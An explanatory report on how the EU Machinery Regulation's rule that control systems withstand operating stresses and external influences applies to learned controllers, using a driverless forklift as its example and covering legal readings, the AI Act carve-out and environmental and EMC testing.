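# Requiring machine control systems to withstand operating stresses and external influences: what the rule means for learned controllers

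## What does the rule require of a machine's control system?

Machinery must meet a list of health and safety requirements before its manufacturer may put it on the European Union market. One requirement is that the control system, the part of a machine that turns incoming signals into movement, must withstand the stresses of its intended operation and influences from outside. This requirement dates from 1989, when programmable electronics were much rarer in machines than they are now. Its current version is in Annex III, section 1.2.1, of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The requirement covers controllers that engineers train from data as well as those they program by hand.

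A driverless forklift, for example, might carry pallets between a loading dock and racks, in aisles where people also walk. Laser scanners and cameras measure the distance to walls, racks and pedestrians, wheel sensors measure speed, and a load cell measures the weight on the forks. Many times a second, a computer combines these signals and sends commands to the drive motor, steering, brakes and mast. The sensors, computer, software and outputs together make up the control system. The Regulation does not define the term, but the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2024), a commentary on the law that the Regulation replaces, defines it similarly. Under that definition, a control system responds to input signals from the machine, its operators or external equipment and generates output signals for the actuators, the motors and valves that move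 the machine.

The forklift's controller works in a closed loop. Each command changes the truck's position and speed, which changes the sensor readings the controller uses to compute the next command, so errors can accumulate. A slightly wrong steering command brings the truck closer to a rack than planned, and the controller has to compute its next command from that position.

The Regulation defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping the truck when a person steps into its path is a safety function, but finding the shortest route to a rack is not. A safety function often brings the machine to a safe state, in which it endangers nobody. For a forklift on a level floor, this means standing still with the brakes on. If the forks hold a pallet four metres up, the mast must also keep it there, and on a ramp the brakes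 must hold without battery power.

In a conventional controller, an engineer writes the rule that connects inputs to outputs, such as braking if a scanner detects an obstacle within two metres. In a learned controller, a training procedure fits that rule, usually by adjusting a neural network's parameters until its outputs match recorded examples or score well in simulation. The situations used in training form the training distribution. Nobody has specified what the network should do in situations outside that distribution, and an engineer cannot find out by reading the program.

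### Point (a), phrase by phrase

Section 1.2.1 sets a general duty to design and build control systems to prevent hazardous situations from arising, followed by six lettered points. Point (a) requires control systems to be able to withstand, "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", both "the intended operating stresses" and "intended and unintended external influences". These influences include "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation".

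Under the opening qualifier, the protection required depends on the machine's operating conditions and on what a failure could cause. A circuit board in a stationary packaging machine needs less protection against vibration than the same board on a forklift that crosses floor joints all day. A stress that could at worst leave a pallet undelivered also matters less than one that could stop the machine from detecting people. The manufacturer first judges how much protection is needed, and an inspector may later disagree.

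Intended operating stresses are the loads that intended use puts on the control system. The phrase is older than the Regulation, and the European Commission's guide read the older text as covering mechanical effects such as shocks, vibration and abrasion; conditions such as humidity, extreme temperatures, corrosive atmospheres and dust; and electromagnetic radiation. The mechanical effects and radiation can come from the machine or its surroundings. The Commission did not sort these examples into stresses and influences, but the distinction matters little because the same duty applies to both.

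Everything in the Commission's list damages or disturbs hardware. A learned controller can also fail because of influences that leave the hardware unaffected. When low sun through the dock door falls on the forklift's camera, the network can fail to detect a pedestrian even though every component works to its specification. The words "external influences" are not limited to things that harm components, so on a plain reading point (a) covers glare. An unusually heavy pallet is likewise an operating stress. It lengthens the stopping distance, so a controller trained only with light pallets may brake too late.

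"Intended" external influences are harder to interpret, because the text leaves open whose intention counts. Since the attacks belong to the same group, the word most naturally refers to an influence that somebody causes on purpose, such as a fleet manager sending a remote command or a stranger jamming the radio. Dust, rain and stray radio noise would be unintended.

The wording on malicious attempts covers only reasonably foreseeable attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation, so it is narrower than a general duty of cybersecurity. Feeding a forklift a false position may well create a hazardous situation, but copying its route data does not. A warehouse worker who tapes over a scanner to end nuisance stops fits better under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Regulation defines as use outside the instructions that may result from readily predictable human behaviour.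 The Regulation has no matching definition of a foreseeable attack, even though attackers are harder to predict than hurried employees. EN 50742, the standard that CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) proposes in draft for this part of point (a), is still unpublished.

### Faults, power failures and radiation

Point (a) covers the stresses and external influences a control system must withstand. Under point (b), a fault in the system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, and under point (c), neither must an error in its logic. Stresses, faults and errors are fairly easy to tell apart in a conventional controller. Cold is a stress, a solder joint that cracks in the cold is a fault, and a wrong sign in a formula is an error. The network's failure to detect the pedestrian in the glare fits at least two of these descriptions, because an external influence exposed a weakness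 in the trained logic. The choice of label does not help the manufacturer, because a hazardous situation is a breach under all three points.

Under Section 1.2.6, an interruption or fluctuation in the supply of power or data, or its return after an interruption, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The section calls for particular attention to certain cases, most of which concern starting and stopping. When the forklift's battery contact closes again after a jolt, the truck must not start unexpectedly. If it loses its connection to the warehouse server after receiving a stop command, it must still stop. It must not drop its load, and its protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. Section 1.2.1 similarly requires that a failed or faulty connection in wireless control not lead to a hazardous situation.

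Section 1.5.11 requires machinery to be designed so that external radiation does not interfere with its operation. In practice, engineers apply it to radio-frequency interference. Visible light is also electromagnetic radiation, so the section could cover sunlight hitting the forklift's camera, though the Commission's comments on control systems give no such example.

### The wording from 1989 to 2023

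The rule first appeared in *Council Directive 89/392/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1989). Section 1.2.1 required control systems to "withstand the rigours of normal use and external factors" and required that errors in logic not lead to dangerous situations. Apart from a short general duty, it contained nothing else. Separate sections covered power failure, control circuit failure and software, but the software section required only that the software between operator and machine be "user-friendly". The directive as adopted excluded mobile equipment and lifting equipment, so it would not have covered a forklift, driverless or not.

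That text was codified in 1998 and followed by the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which has applied since the end of 2009. The 2006 directive replaced the rigours of normal use with "intended operating stresses", a phrase that ties the stress more closely to the use the manufacturer has specified. It moved failures of the control circuit into section 1.2.1, as a duty concerning faults in "the hardware or the software", and added foreseeable human error. For cable-less control, it required an automatic stop whenever correct signals failed to arrive. It also allowed protective devices to give a stop command when the power or the control circuit failed, whereas the 1989 text had required them to remain fully effective.

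The 2023 text added the qualifier about circumstances and risks, the words "intended and unintended", and the reference to malicious attempts. The older phrase, "intended operating stresses and external influences", could be read as covering only intended influences, and the new wording rules that reading out. The European Parliament and Council also extended section 1.2.6, which already covered the power supply, to communication networks. In the duty on faults, they replaced "software" with "logic", which fits trained parameters at least as well as written code. For wireless control, they dropped the compulsory stop and kept only the requirement that no hazardous situation may follow. Other new provisions concern what the Regulation calls self-evolving behaviour, meaning behaviour or logic that machine learning can shape or change. A 2026 amendment altered the Regulation's treatment of AI.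 Point (a) does not distinguish between trained and programmed controllers.

The new text does not yet have a complete official guide. IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, reports on its news page *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Commission's expert group on machinery endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, and that the Commission issued them as a "Temporary and Partial Publication". One of the four covers point (a) and the related duties on tampering. The complete guide was due by the end of 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI-supported safety functions. Neither the old guide nor the new one is legally binding.

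### Keep working, or stay safe?

The Regulation does not define "withstand". The word could mean that the control system must keep working correctly under the stress, or that it may fail as long as its failure endangers nobody. A forklift that stops whenever its camera faces the sun complies with point (a) only on the second reading.

The stricter reading has a fair case. Elsewhere in Annex III, "withstand" plainly means endure. Section 1.3.2 requires the parts of a machine to withstand the stresses of use, and a fork that bends under its load has not withstood them, even if the bending is harmless. The section separately requires fragments to be contained where a risk of rupture remains. Section 1.2.1 might follow the same pattern, with point (a) requiring endurance and point (b) covering what happens when that endurance fails. The European Commission leans this way on at least one subject,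 since it wrote in its guide that electromagnetic radiation must not affect the "correct functioning" of control systems. Section 1.5.11 likewise protects the machine's operation, not only the people near it.

The case for the other reading is stronger. Under the second general principle in Part B of Annex III, each requirement applies only when the corresponding hazard exists. A forklift that halts in a cold store with its brakes on and its forks lowered has created no hazard, so it is hard to see which duty it has breached. The opening sentence of section 1.2.1 also states that the aim is to prevent hazardous situations. Since 2006 the law has allowed protective devices to give a stop command, which would make little sense if it demanded uninterrupted service. The inclusion of malicious attempts also supports this reading. A strong enough jammer defeats any radio link, so a duty to keep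 working through jamming would be impossible to meet, but a truck can stop when it loses its link.

On balance, a control system withstands a stress if it causes no hazardous situation under that stress, either by continuing to work correctly or by going to a safe state. This is an inference from the text, and the Commission's guide to the 2006 directive does not settle the matter. The Commission names stopping a function or removing its power as ways to control a hazard, but it does so in its comments on faults. Section 1.5.11 fits this reading slightly less well. The principle about hazards applies to that section too, but a manufacturer whose machine stopped at every burst of radio noise would have a weaker argument there than under point (a).

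The lenient reading gives manufacturers less relief than it might seem to, because the control system must still bring the machine to a safe state under the same stress. Whatever detects the trouble and applies the brakes must work in the cold, the vibration and the glare. The European Commission makes the related point that machines that keep running after a fault, for instance on duplicate parts, need a means of detecting the fault so that they can reach or maintain a safe state. Learned controllers differ most from older ones in fault detection. A broken wire can trip a relay, but a neural network produces a steering angle from a glare-filled image just as it does from a clear one. Without a separate check, nothing shows that the angle from the glare-filled image is unreliable.

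Stopping is not always safe, either. A forklift that stops dead with a raised load may tip, and one that stops across a fire exit blocks an escape route. This may be why the legislators dropped the compulsory stop for wireless machines, although the articles and annexes contain no stated reason. Frequent stops can also put operators at risk. The Commission notes in its guide that when moving parts jam, operators often have to intervene quickly to avoid lost production, which makes dangerous intervention more likely. The same would apply to a truck that stops in the aisle twenty times a day. Section 1.6.4 requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene.

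### How the manufacturer fixes the list of stresses

Point (a) does not specify which temperatures, accelerations or field strengths the control system must withstand, so the manufacturer derives them from a risk assessment. Part B makes this assessment compulsory and sets it out as a repeated cycle. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and identifies the hazards and hazardous situations that may arise within those limits. The manufacturer then estimates each risk by combining the severity of a possible injury with its probability, decides whether the risk needs reducing and, if so, reduces it. Under point (d) of section 1.2.1, the same assessment must also establish the limits of the safety functions.

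Suppose the forklift's instructions specify indoor use, temperatures from 5 to 40 °C, floors with a slope of no more than 3% and pallets of up to 1,200 kg. These figures are invented, but real instructions contain similar ones, and they matter legally because the Regulation defines intended use by reference to the instructions. The control system then has to withstand 40 °C, vibration from a warehouse floor and a full pallet, but it doesn't have to be designed for use in a quarry.

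This gives the manufacturer considerable influence over the test its own product must pass, and an incentive to write narrow instructions. That influence is limited because the requirements also cover "foreseeable abnormal situations" and the design must take account of foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer who sells trucks for loading docks can foresee that a dock door will stand open in winter, that somebody will load 1,400 kg, that a sprinkler will go off, and that low sun will shine across the floor. A warning in the manual is not enough where a design measure is available, because Section 1.1.2 requires the manufacturer first to eliminate the hazard or minimise the risk by design, then to add protective measures, and only then to inform users of the risks that remain.

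The list of stresses and influences that a conventional controller must withstand is short, because engineers know from long experience which physical quantities disrupt electronics. For a learned controller, the list has no obvious end, because it covers any condition that makes the network's output worse, which may include a new pattern of floor tape or a pedestrian in an unusual coat. The duty extends only to foreseeable conditions, so its scope depends largely on how hard the manufacturer has looked for them.

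Part B also contains a concession. The requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes it impossible to meet their objectives, the machine must approach them as far as possible. The clause goes back to 1989. In the recitals to that year's directive, the Council of the European Communities also wrote that the requirements must be applied "with discernment", taking into account the state of the art at the time of construction and technical and economic requirements. Legislators kept that passage almost unchanged in 2006. The concession applies only if the objective itself is out of reach, so a manufacturer cannot rely on it merely because no known method makes a neural network reliable in every kind of light. If an ordinary laser scanner can stop the forklift for a pedestrian in full sun, the state of the art permits a safe truck, even if the manufacturer would prefer to use a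 neural network. The concession helps a manufacturer more where no conventional device can do the job, for example in recognising that a person who is still outside the truck's path is about to step into it.

### How a standard makes the duty testable

Even a complete list of stresses is not enough for a laboratory to test a controller. A vibration test, for example, also requires a frequency range, an acceleration, a duration, and a statement of what the controller must do throughout. Technical standards supply these details.

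A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request and whose reference then appears in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Following it is voluntary, but a manufacturer who does so obtains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take the machine to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show with its own evidence that the machine complies. The Council of the European Communities set up this arrangement for machinery in 1989, and listed shortcomings in the standards themselves among the reasons why a machine with the official mark might still be dangerous.

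The European Commission's guide refers to two standards for the safety-related parts of control systems, EN ISO 13849-1 and EN 62061. EN ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from a to e, with each level tied to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The forklift's manufacturer would estimate the risk of hitting a pedestrian and derive the level that the stopping function needs. It would then choose an architecture that can reach that level, such as two independent channels that check each other, and validate the hardware and software. C-type standards cover particular kinds of machine and give guidance on the level for their usual safety functions. Other standards cover the physical tests for heat, vibration and electrical interference.

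The Commission must cite standards again under the new Regulation. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026) record that, in April 2026, the Commission had not yet made its first decision to do so and that publication was "a matter of priority". Until the Commission cites a standard under the Regulation, following that standard gives a manufacturer useful evidence of compliance but no presumption of it.

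## Which legal duties apply when the controller is learned?

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, most manufacturers check their own machines against Annex III, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE marking. Stricter procedures apply to the product categories in Annex I. Some of these require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Whether a learned controller needs one depends on whether it performs a safety function and has "self-evolving" behaviour, a term the Regulation does not define.

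A controller that keeps learning in the customer's warehouse is self-evolving under any reading of the term. The dispute is about networks with frozen weights, meaning that the manufacturer fixes the numbers fitted in training before delivery and the machine never changes them.

### A learned controller with no safety function

Suppose a neural network steers the driverless forklift and sets its speed, while a conventional laser scanner and a separate safety circuit stop the truck for pedestrians. The network belongs to the control system, so points (a) to (c) of section 1.2.1 apply to it, and the truck must stay safe even when glare or radio noise makes the network steer badly. The manufacturer can rely on the scanner to show this, but only for the hazards the scanner covers, and one that scans at ankle height does not keep the mast from hitting an overhead pipe.

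The manufacturer does not need a notified body for the steering network, because the machine-learning entries in Part A of Annex I cover only systems "ensuring safety functions" and the annex does not otherwise list ordinary forklifts. Under Article 25(4), the manufacturer uses internal production control, which means it compiles the technical documentation, monitors its production and declares conformity on its own responsibility.

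Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe a network as having no safety function, but their description does not determine whether it has one. If the risk assessment relies on the network to slow the machine near people, so that a collision would only bruise them, slowing down is a protective measure and the network performs a safety function.

### A learned component that performs a safety function

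The manufacturer might instead replace the scanner with a camera and a network that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. If that network counts as self-evolving, Part A covers it whether or not it is sold separately. Point 5 covers safety components that a supplier sells separately. Point 6 covers systems embedded in a machine, "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body needs to assess only the detection system, not the mast or the battery. According to Recital 54, in the preamble to the European Union's Regulation on machinery, a builder who buys an assessed component does not have to get the machine certified again merely because it contains that component.

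The manufacturer can choose between three procedures. Under type-examination, the notified body examines the design and certifies the type, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. Under full quality assurance, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. Under unit verification, the notified body examines each machine individually, which suits one-off designs.

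A conventional laser scanner that detects people falls under Part B of Annex I. Its manufacturer may declare conformity without a notified body if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that products under Part A always need a notified body.

The legislators justified this strictness in recital 54 by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems. Opacity also weakens an older means of inspection, the authorities' power under Article 10(3) to request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as understandable to humans, which covers the short program that runs a network but not the millions of weights that determine its output.

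A type-examination certificate issued under the 2006 directive remains valid until it expires, but the product must also meet any new requirements that apply to it. According to the same minutes, a supplier can cover these new requirements with a supplementary certificate limited to AI safety, cyber-safety or both.

### A controller that keeps learning after sale

The Regulation allows a machine to learn after sale, within limits. Under point (d) of section 1.2.1, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. For example, a forklift may learn to take corners more smoothly or find a quicker route, but it may not learn to brake later for pedestrians after months in quiet aisles.

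Because the prohibition covers any change that "could" create a hazard, the manufacturer has to block such changes in advance. It can exclude the safety functions from learning, or confine each learned value to a range it has shown to be safe. Setting a safe range works for a single number such as a braking distance, but is much harder for a network in which thousands of weights change together and none corresponds to a braking distance.

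The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and recital 32 extends this to planned software updates. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a hazard or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary, so planned learning does not count as one. A warehouse operator that retrains the network on its own recordings, in a way the manufacturer did not plan, may well make a substantial modification. If so, Article 18 gives the operator the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment.

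A learning system that performs a safety function clearly needs assessment by a notified body, but one that only plans routes does not. Type-examination is poorly suited to a safety function that keeps learning, because the certificate refers to the version the notified body examined, and after a month of learning the truck runs on different weights. A notified body could assess the learning procedure and its bounds together with the initial network, but the Regulation has no special procedure for this.

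### Extra duties for self-evolving behaviour

Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for machinery whose "behaviour or logic" is wholly or partly self-evolving and which is meant to work with some autonomy. Unlike the Annex I entries, this passage is not limited to safety functions, so at least part of it can also apply to the steering network.

The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer defines both, for instance as carrying pallets in mapped aisles below a set speed and lifting height. This requirement is stricter than point (a) because it is not qualified by circumstances and risks and does not mention hazardous situations. A truck that drives into a locked, empty aisle outside that space arguably breaches it. The manufacturer could reply that the requirements of Annex III apply only where the corresponding hazard exists.

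The control system must also enable recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and these data must be kept for a year. The Regulation does not specify which data. If the forklift's camera produced ten images a second of 100 kilobytes each, sixteen hours a day, a full record would come to about 21 terabytes a year. A log of detections and stop commands would take up very little space, but it would not show why the network missed somebody. A separate duty, which also covers programmed controllers, requires a five-year log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

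Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. An engineer can correct a programmed controller by finding and rewriting the faulty line. Because a network has no such line, correcting it means overriding it while the truck is moving, returning to an earlier version or installing a retrained one. Since "at all times" suggests an override and "inherent safety" suggests a lasting repair, a careful manufacturer would provide both.

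Outside section 1.2.1, the ergonomics rules require self-evolving machinery, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. A forklift could do this by projecting its planned path onto the floor.

### Do frozen weights count as self-evolving?

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the duties also apply to networks frozen after training. On its reading, the Regulation concerns a system's capability to adapt through learning, whenever that learning took place. It argues that training makes a network's behaviour hard to predict and that fixing the weights afterwards does not change this. It therefore includes pre-trained classifiers and controllers that learned by trial and error before the manufacturer froze them. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so this reading would bring it customers, and it appeals to "expert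 interpretations" without naming any. Recital 54 still gives the argument some support, since a frozen network is as dependent on data and as opaque as one that is still learning.

On the narrower reading, a self-evolving system is one that changes itself, which excludes a frozen network because only engineers change it, and only in the factory. Recital 55 exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" from the rules on third-party assessment. The risk assessment provisions similarly concern evolution during the product's lifecycle, and section 1.2.1 mentions a learning phase of the machine itself. But recital 55 also describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits handwritten code better than a trained network, so a frozen network meets the first description but arguably not the second.

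On balance, the narrow reading fits the wording better than the broad one, though it fits the legislators' reasons less well. The group drafting the Commission's guide had not agreed on a text by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions. Its sub-group on AI-powered safety functions had 41 members, according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025). The *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions", so the sub-group's leader wrote a base text for the others to comment on. Binding interpretation is in any case up to the Court of Justice, as the Commission pointed out in the minutes of the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

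The dispute matters less than it seems for a supplier that sells camera systems separately. A frozen detector outside Part A would still fall under Part B as a device that detects people, and the supplier could avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. At that meeting, in April 2025, the representative of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines used AI-based safety systems. The European Commission also ruled out any exemption for Part B products whose standards arrive late.

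The dispute matters more for a truck builder that develops its own detector. The Regulation defines safety components as products placed on the market independently, so a detector that the builder never sells separately is probably not a Part B product. The forklift is not in Annex I either. On the narrow reading, no outside body would have to examine the network that stops the truck for pedestrians. If a builder relies on this reading and it is wrong, the builder will have sold trucks without the assessment the law required.

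### How machinery moved within the AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), sets rules for AI across all sectors, with the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product requires third-party assessment under a law listed in Annex I of the AI Act. For laws in Section A of that annex, such as those on toys and medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly alongside the product law. For laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft, legislators or the Commission have to write corresponding duties into the product law.

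*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. This amendment, part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. For high-risk AI in machinery, the only parts of the AI Act that now apply directly are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and articles on amendments to other laws, transition and review. Provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI under an authority's supervision, will also apply once the Machinery Regulation contains the high-risk requirements.

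The Commission must replace the rest by adopting delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the "relevant requirements" of Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act and of its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. Many of those requirements have at least a partial counterpart in the Machinery Regulation.

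| AI Act | Subject | Closest duty already in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | Risk assessment, including foreseeable evolution |
| Article 10 | Quality of training and test data | No specific duty on data quality |
| Articles 11 and 13 | Technical documentation and information for users | Technical documentation and instructions for use |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs and their retention | One-year and five-year records under section 1.2.1 |
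| Article 14 | Human oversight | Stop controls and the duty to keep the machine correctable |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Section 1.2.1, points (a) to (c), and section 1.1.9 on corruption of software and data |
| Article 17 | Quality management | Procedures for series production |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | Sample tests and complaint registers, where the risks justify them |
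| Article 73 | Reporting of serious incidents | Duty to inform authorities of non-conforming machines that present a risk |

The Commission has some discretion in deciding which requirements are relevant and how to reflect them. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months and can extend that period by another two. The Commission therefore has to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the August date. In August 2026, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, still described the acts as future ones and noted that the effect of the change would depend on their content.

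Until the Commission cites standards on high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, a system that follows harmonised standards cited under the AI Act is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". The same applies to common specifications, which the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. On the most natural reading, this presumption covers only the requirements that the delegated acts will add, so it does not help a manufacturer show conformity with point (a).

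It also depends on standards that are late. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. For machinery, the European Commission requested standards on AI-powered safety features in January 2025, with the most urgent work under that request due by 20 January 2026. Technical documents on AI in safety functions, such as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440, give no presumption of conformity.

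### What Article 15 requires

Of the provisions the Commission must carry over, Article 15 of the AI Act is the closest to the rule on stresses and external influences. It requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

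For robustness, Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. The article lists redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve this. A forklift that detects a problem and stops can therefore count as robust, much as it can "withstand" a stress under point (a) by going to a safe state.

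Systems that continue to learn must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a forklift might misclassify a shadow in an aisle as an obstacle and begin to avoid the aisle. It would then collect no more images there, so it could not learn to correct the error.

The article's cybersecurity provisions cover manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause a network to make mistakes. Point (a) covers such attacks only in general terms.

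Article 15 would add declared accuracy figures, consistency over the whole lifecycle and a list of attacks specific to AI. It would not specify how good a detector has to be. The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" do not determine whether a network that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand is good enough.

### Does the move leave a legal gap?

The machinery industry defends the move on the grounds that the two laws overlapped. A camera system that stops a forklift would have had to meet two sets of requirements, perhaps with two assessors. At the April 2025 meeting of the expert group, Ireland asked whether machinery and AI would need different notified bodies, and the European Commission had no definitive answer. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to recital 27 of the Machinery Regulation, and fixed compliance costs are a greater burden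 for them. EUROGIP expects that, in principle, a manufacturer will now need only one conformity assessment.

The legislators accepted this case in recital 42 of the 2026 amendment, writing that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". But in recital 37 they wrote that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and they listed provisions that already let companies include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management. The duplication was therefore probably less severe than the industry implied, although the uncertainty about notified bodies was real.

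The trade unions' objection to the carve-out is weak for the period up to August 2028. They argue that the carve-out creates a legal gap, because machinery leaves the AI Act's direct rules before replacements exist, but Section 1.2.1 applies to learned controllers from 20 January 2027, with or without delegated acts. Many position papers had asked for a delay to its cyber-safety provisions, but in April 2026 the European Commission foresaw none, and the July amendment left the starting date unchanged. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, so machine builders would not have had to follow them sooner even if machinery had stayed in Section A. Workers wait a year longer for rules on data quality and incident reporting because of this postponement, which also affects medical devices and toys.

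The objection is stronger for the period after August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, or if the Parliament or Council blocks the act, the AI Act's requirements will not apply to machinery by default, although they will apply to products in Section A. The list of provisions to carry over also omits Article 26, under which employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The Commission could hardly add such a duty through Annex III, which governs how manufacturers design and build machines.

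The dispute over frozen weights also affects the new requirements. They will apply only to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), and a system is high-risk under that article only if the product requires third-party assessment. If frozen networks fall outside Part A, a truck builder's own pedestrian detector may be subject to neither notified-body assessment nor the delegated acts. The same condition applied while machinery was in Section A, so this problem predates the 2026 amendment.

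## How are control systems tested against heat, vibration and electrical interference?

Laboratories test a control system by exposing it to heat, vibration or interference at a set level for a set time and monitoring whether it keeps working. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the usual methods in two series, IEC 60068 for climatic and mechanical loads and IEC 61000-4 for electrical disturbances. The required severity depends on the machine, so a product standard or the manufacturer sets the test levels.

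Suppose the forklift's manufacturer also builds wheel loaders and wants to use the same controller in them. The controller is a sealed box with one processor that runs the steering network and a smaller one that operates the brakes. ISO 19014-3 sets the tests for safety-related electronics in earth-moving machinery, which includes loaders. The current edition is also a European standard, CEN's *Earth-moving machinery* (2018). ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) is a draft of the next edition. The test levels in the draft are minimums, and the manufacturer has to check whether they suit the place where the box will be mounted, such as the engine compartment or the cab.

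### Heat, damp, vibration and shock

For the temperature test, the laboratory puts the running box in a climate chamber and cycles the air at least twenty times between −25 °C or colder and 70 °C or hotter. The temperature changes by about 3 °C a minute, so twenty cycles take about 21 hours, plus the time the box spends at each extreme. The laboratory may switch the box off while the chamber cools if heat from the electronics would keep the inside from getting cold enough. A processor that runs a neural network may well give off that much heat.

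A separate thermal shock test changes the temperature faster, and the box can stay switched off. The test is meant to reveal cracks and failed seals caused by materials expanding at different rates.

For the humidity test, the laboratory warms and cools the box in damp air. As the air inside cools and contracts, it can draw moisture in through the seals, and a wet circuit board lets current leak between conductors. In a study for the US nuclear regulator, *Technical Basis for Environmental Qualification of Microprocessor-Based Safety-Related Equipment in Nuclear*, Korsah, Hassan and colleagues (1998) judged that high temperature and high humidity together could pose a significant risk to digital safety equipment.

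The vibration test lasts at least eight hours along each of three axes. A shaker table shakes the box randomly at all frequencies between 10 and 2,000 Hz at once. ISO specifies the vibration's strength at each frequency, which gives an average (root-mean-square) acceleration over the whole range of about 58 m/s², or six times gravity. Almost nine-tenths of the vibration's power lies above 500 Hz. The manufacturer may instead use vibration levels measured on a real loader, but only if they are more severe.

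The shock test simulates a bucket hitting rock. The minimum is a pulse of 150 m/s² lasting 11 milliseconds, and the draft recommends 300 m/s² for 18 milliseconds. The box has to keep running through both. If the pulse has the common half-sine shape, the milder one changes the box's speed by about 1 m/s, equivalent to a fall of about 6 centimetres, and the stronger one is equivalent to a fall of about 60 centimetres.

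Further tests cover dust, salt, chemicals and pressure washing. The draft includes a checklist where the manufacturer records its reason for leaving out a test, such as the housing already being rated dust-tight.

### Static discharges, radio fields and power surges

Electrical tests for industrial equipment imitate disturbances that arrive through the air, along cables or as static from a person's hand. The levels in the table come from an industrial relay's data sheet, reproduced by the retailer Eezee. These levels are typical for industrial equipment, but a safety function may need higher ones.

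| Test | What it imitates | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Electrostatic discharge (IEC 61000-4-2) | A charged person touching the housing | 6 kV by contact, 8 kV through air |
| Radio field (IEC 61000-4-3) | Transmitters nearby | 10 V/m from 80 MHz to 1 GHz |
| Fast transient bursts (IEC 61000-4-4) | Sparks at switching contacts | 2 kV applied directly, 1 kV through a clip on the cable |
| Surge (IEC 61000-4-5) | Lightning and switching in the supply network | 2 kV from the lines to earth, 1 kV between lines |
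| Conducted radio interference (IEC 61000-4-6) | Cables acting as aerials | 10 V from 0.15 to 80 MHz |

Everyday equipment can reach these levels. By the usual free-space formula, a 2-watt handheld radio produces about 10 V/m at one metre and 20 V/m at half a metre. A warehouse worker who hangs a radio beside a forklift's controller may therefore expose the controller to a stronger field than this test does. The relay's test also stops at 1 GHz, below the frequencies that Wi-Fi uses. IEC (2017) extended the radio-field test for safety-related industrial equipment to 6 GHz, which covers the most common Wi-Fi bands.

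In the previous edition of the same standard, IEC (2008) explained why safety equipment needs higher test levels. Ordinary levels are a compromise between technology and cost, and interference will occasionally disrupt equipment tested to them. For safety functions, the standard uses the highest levels of interference that engineers expect in most industrial settings. An alternative is to control the surroundings, for example by shielding cables or keeping transmitters away, and test at lower levels. The forklift's manufacturer could do this in its own test hall but would struggle to do so in a customer's warehouse.

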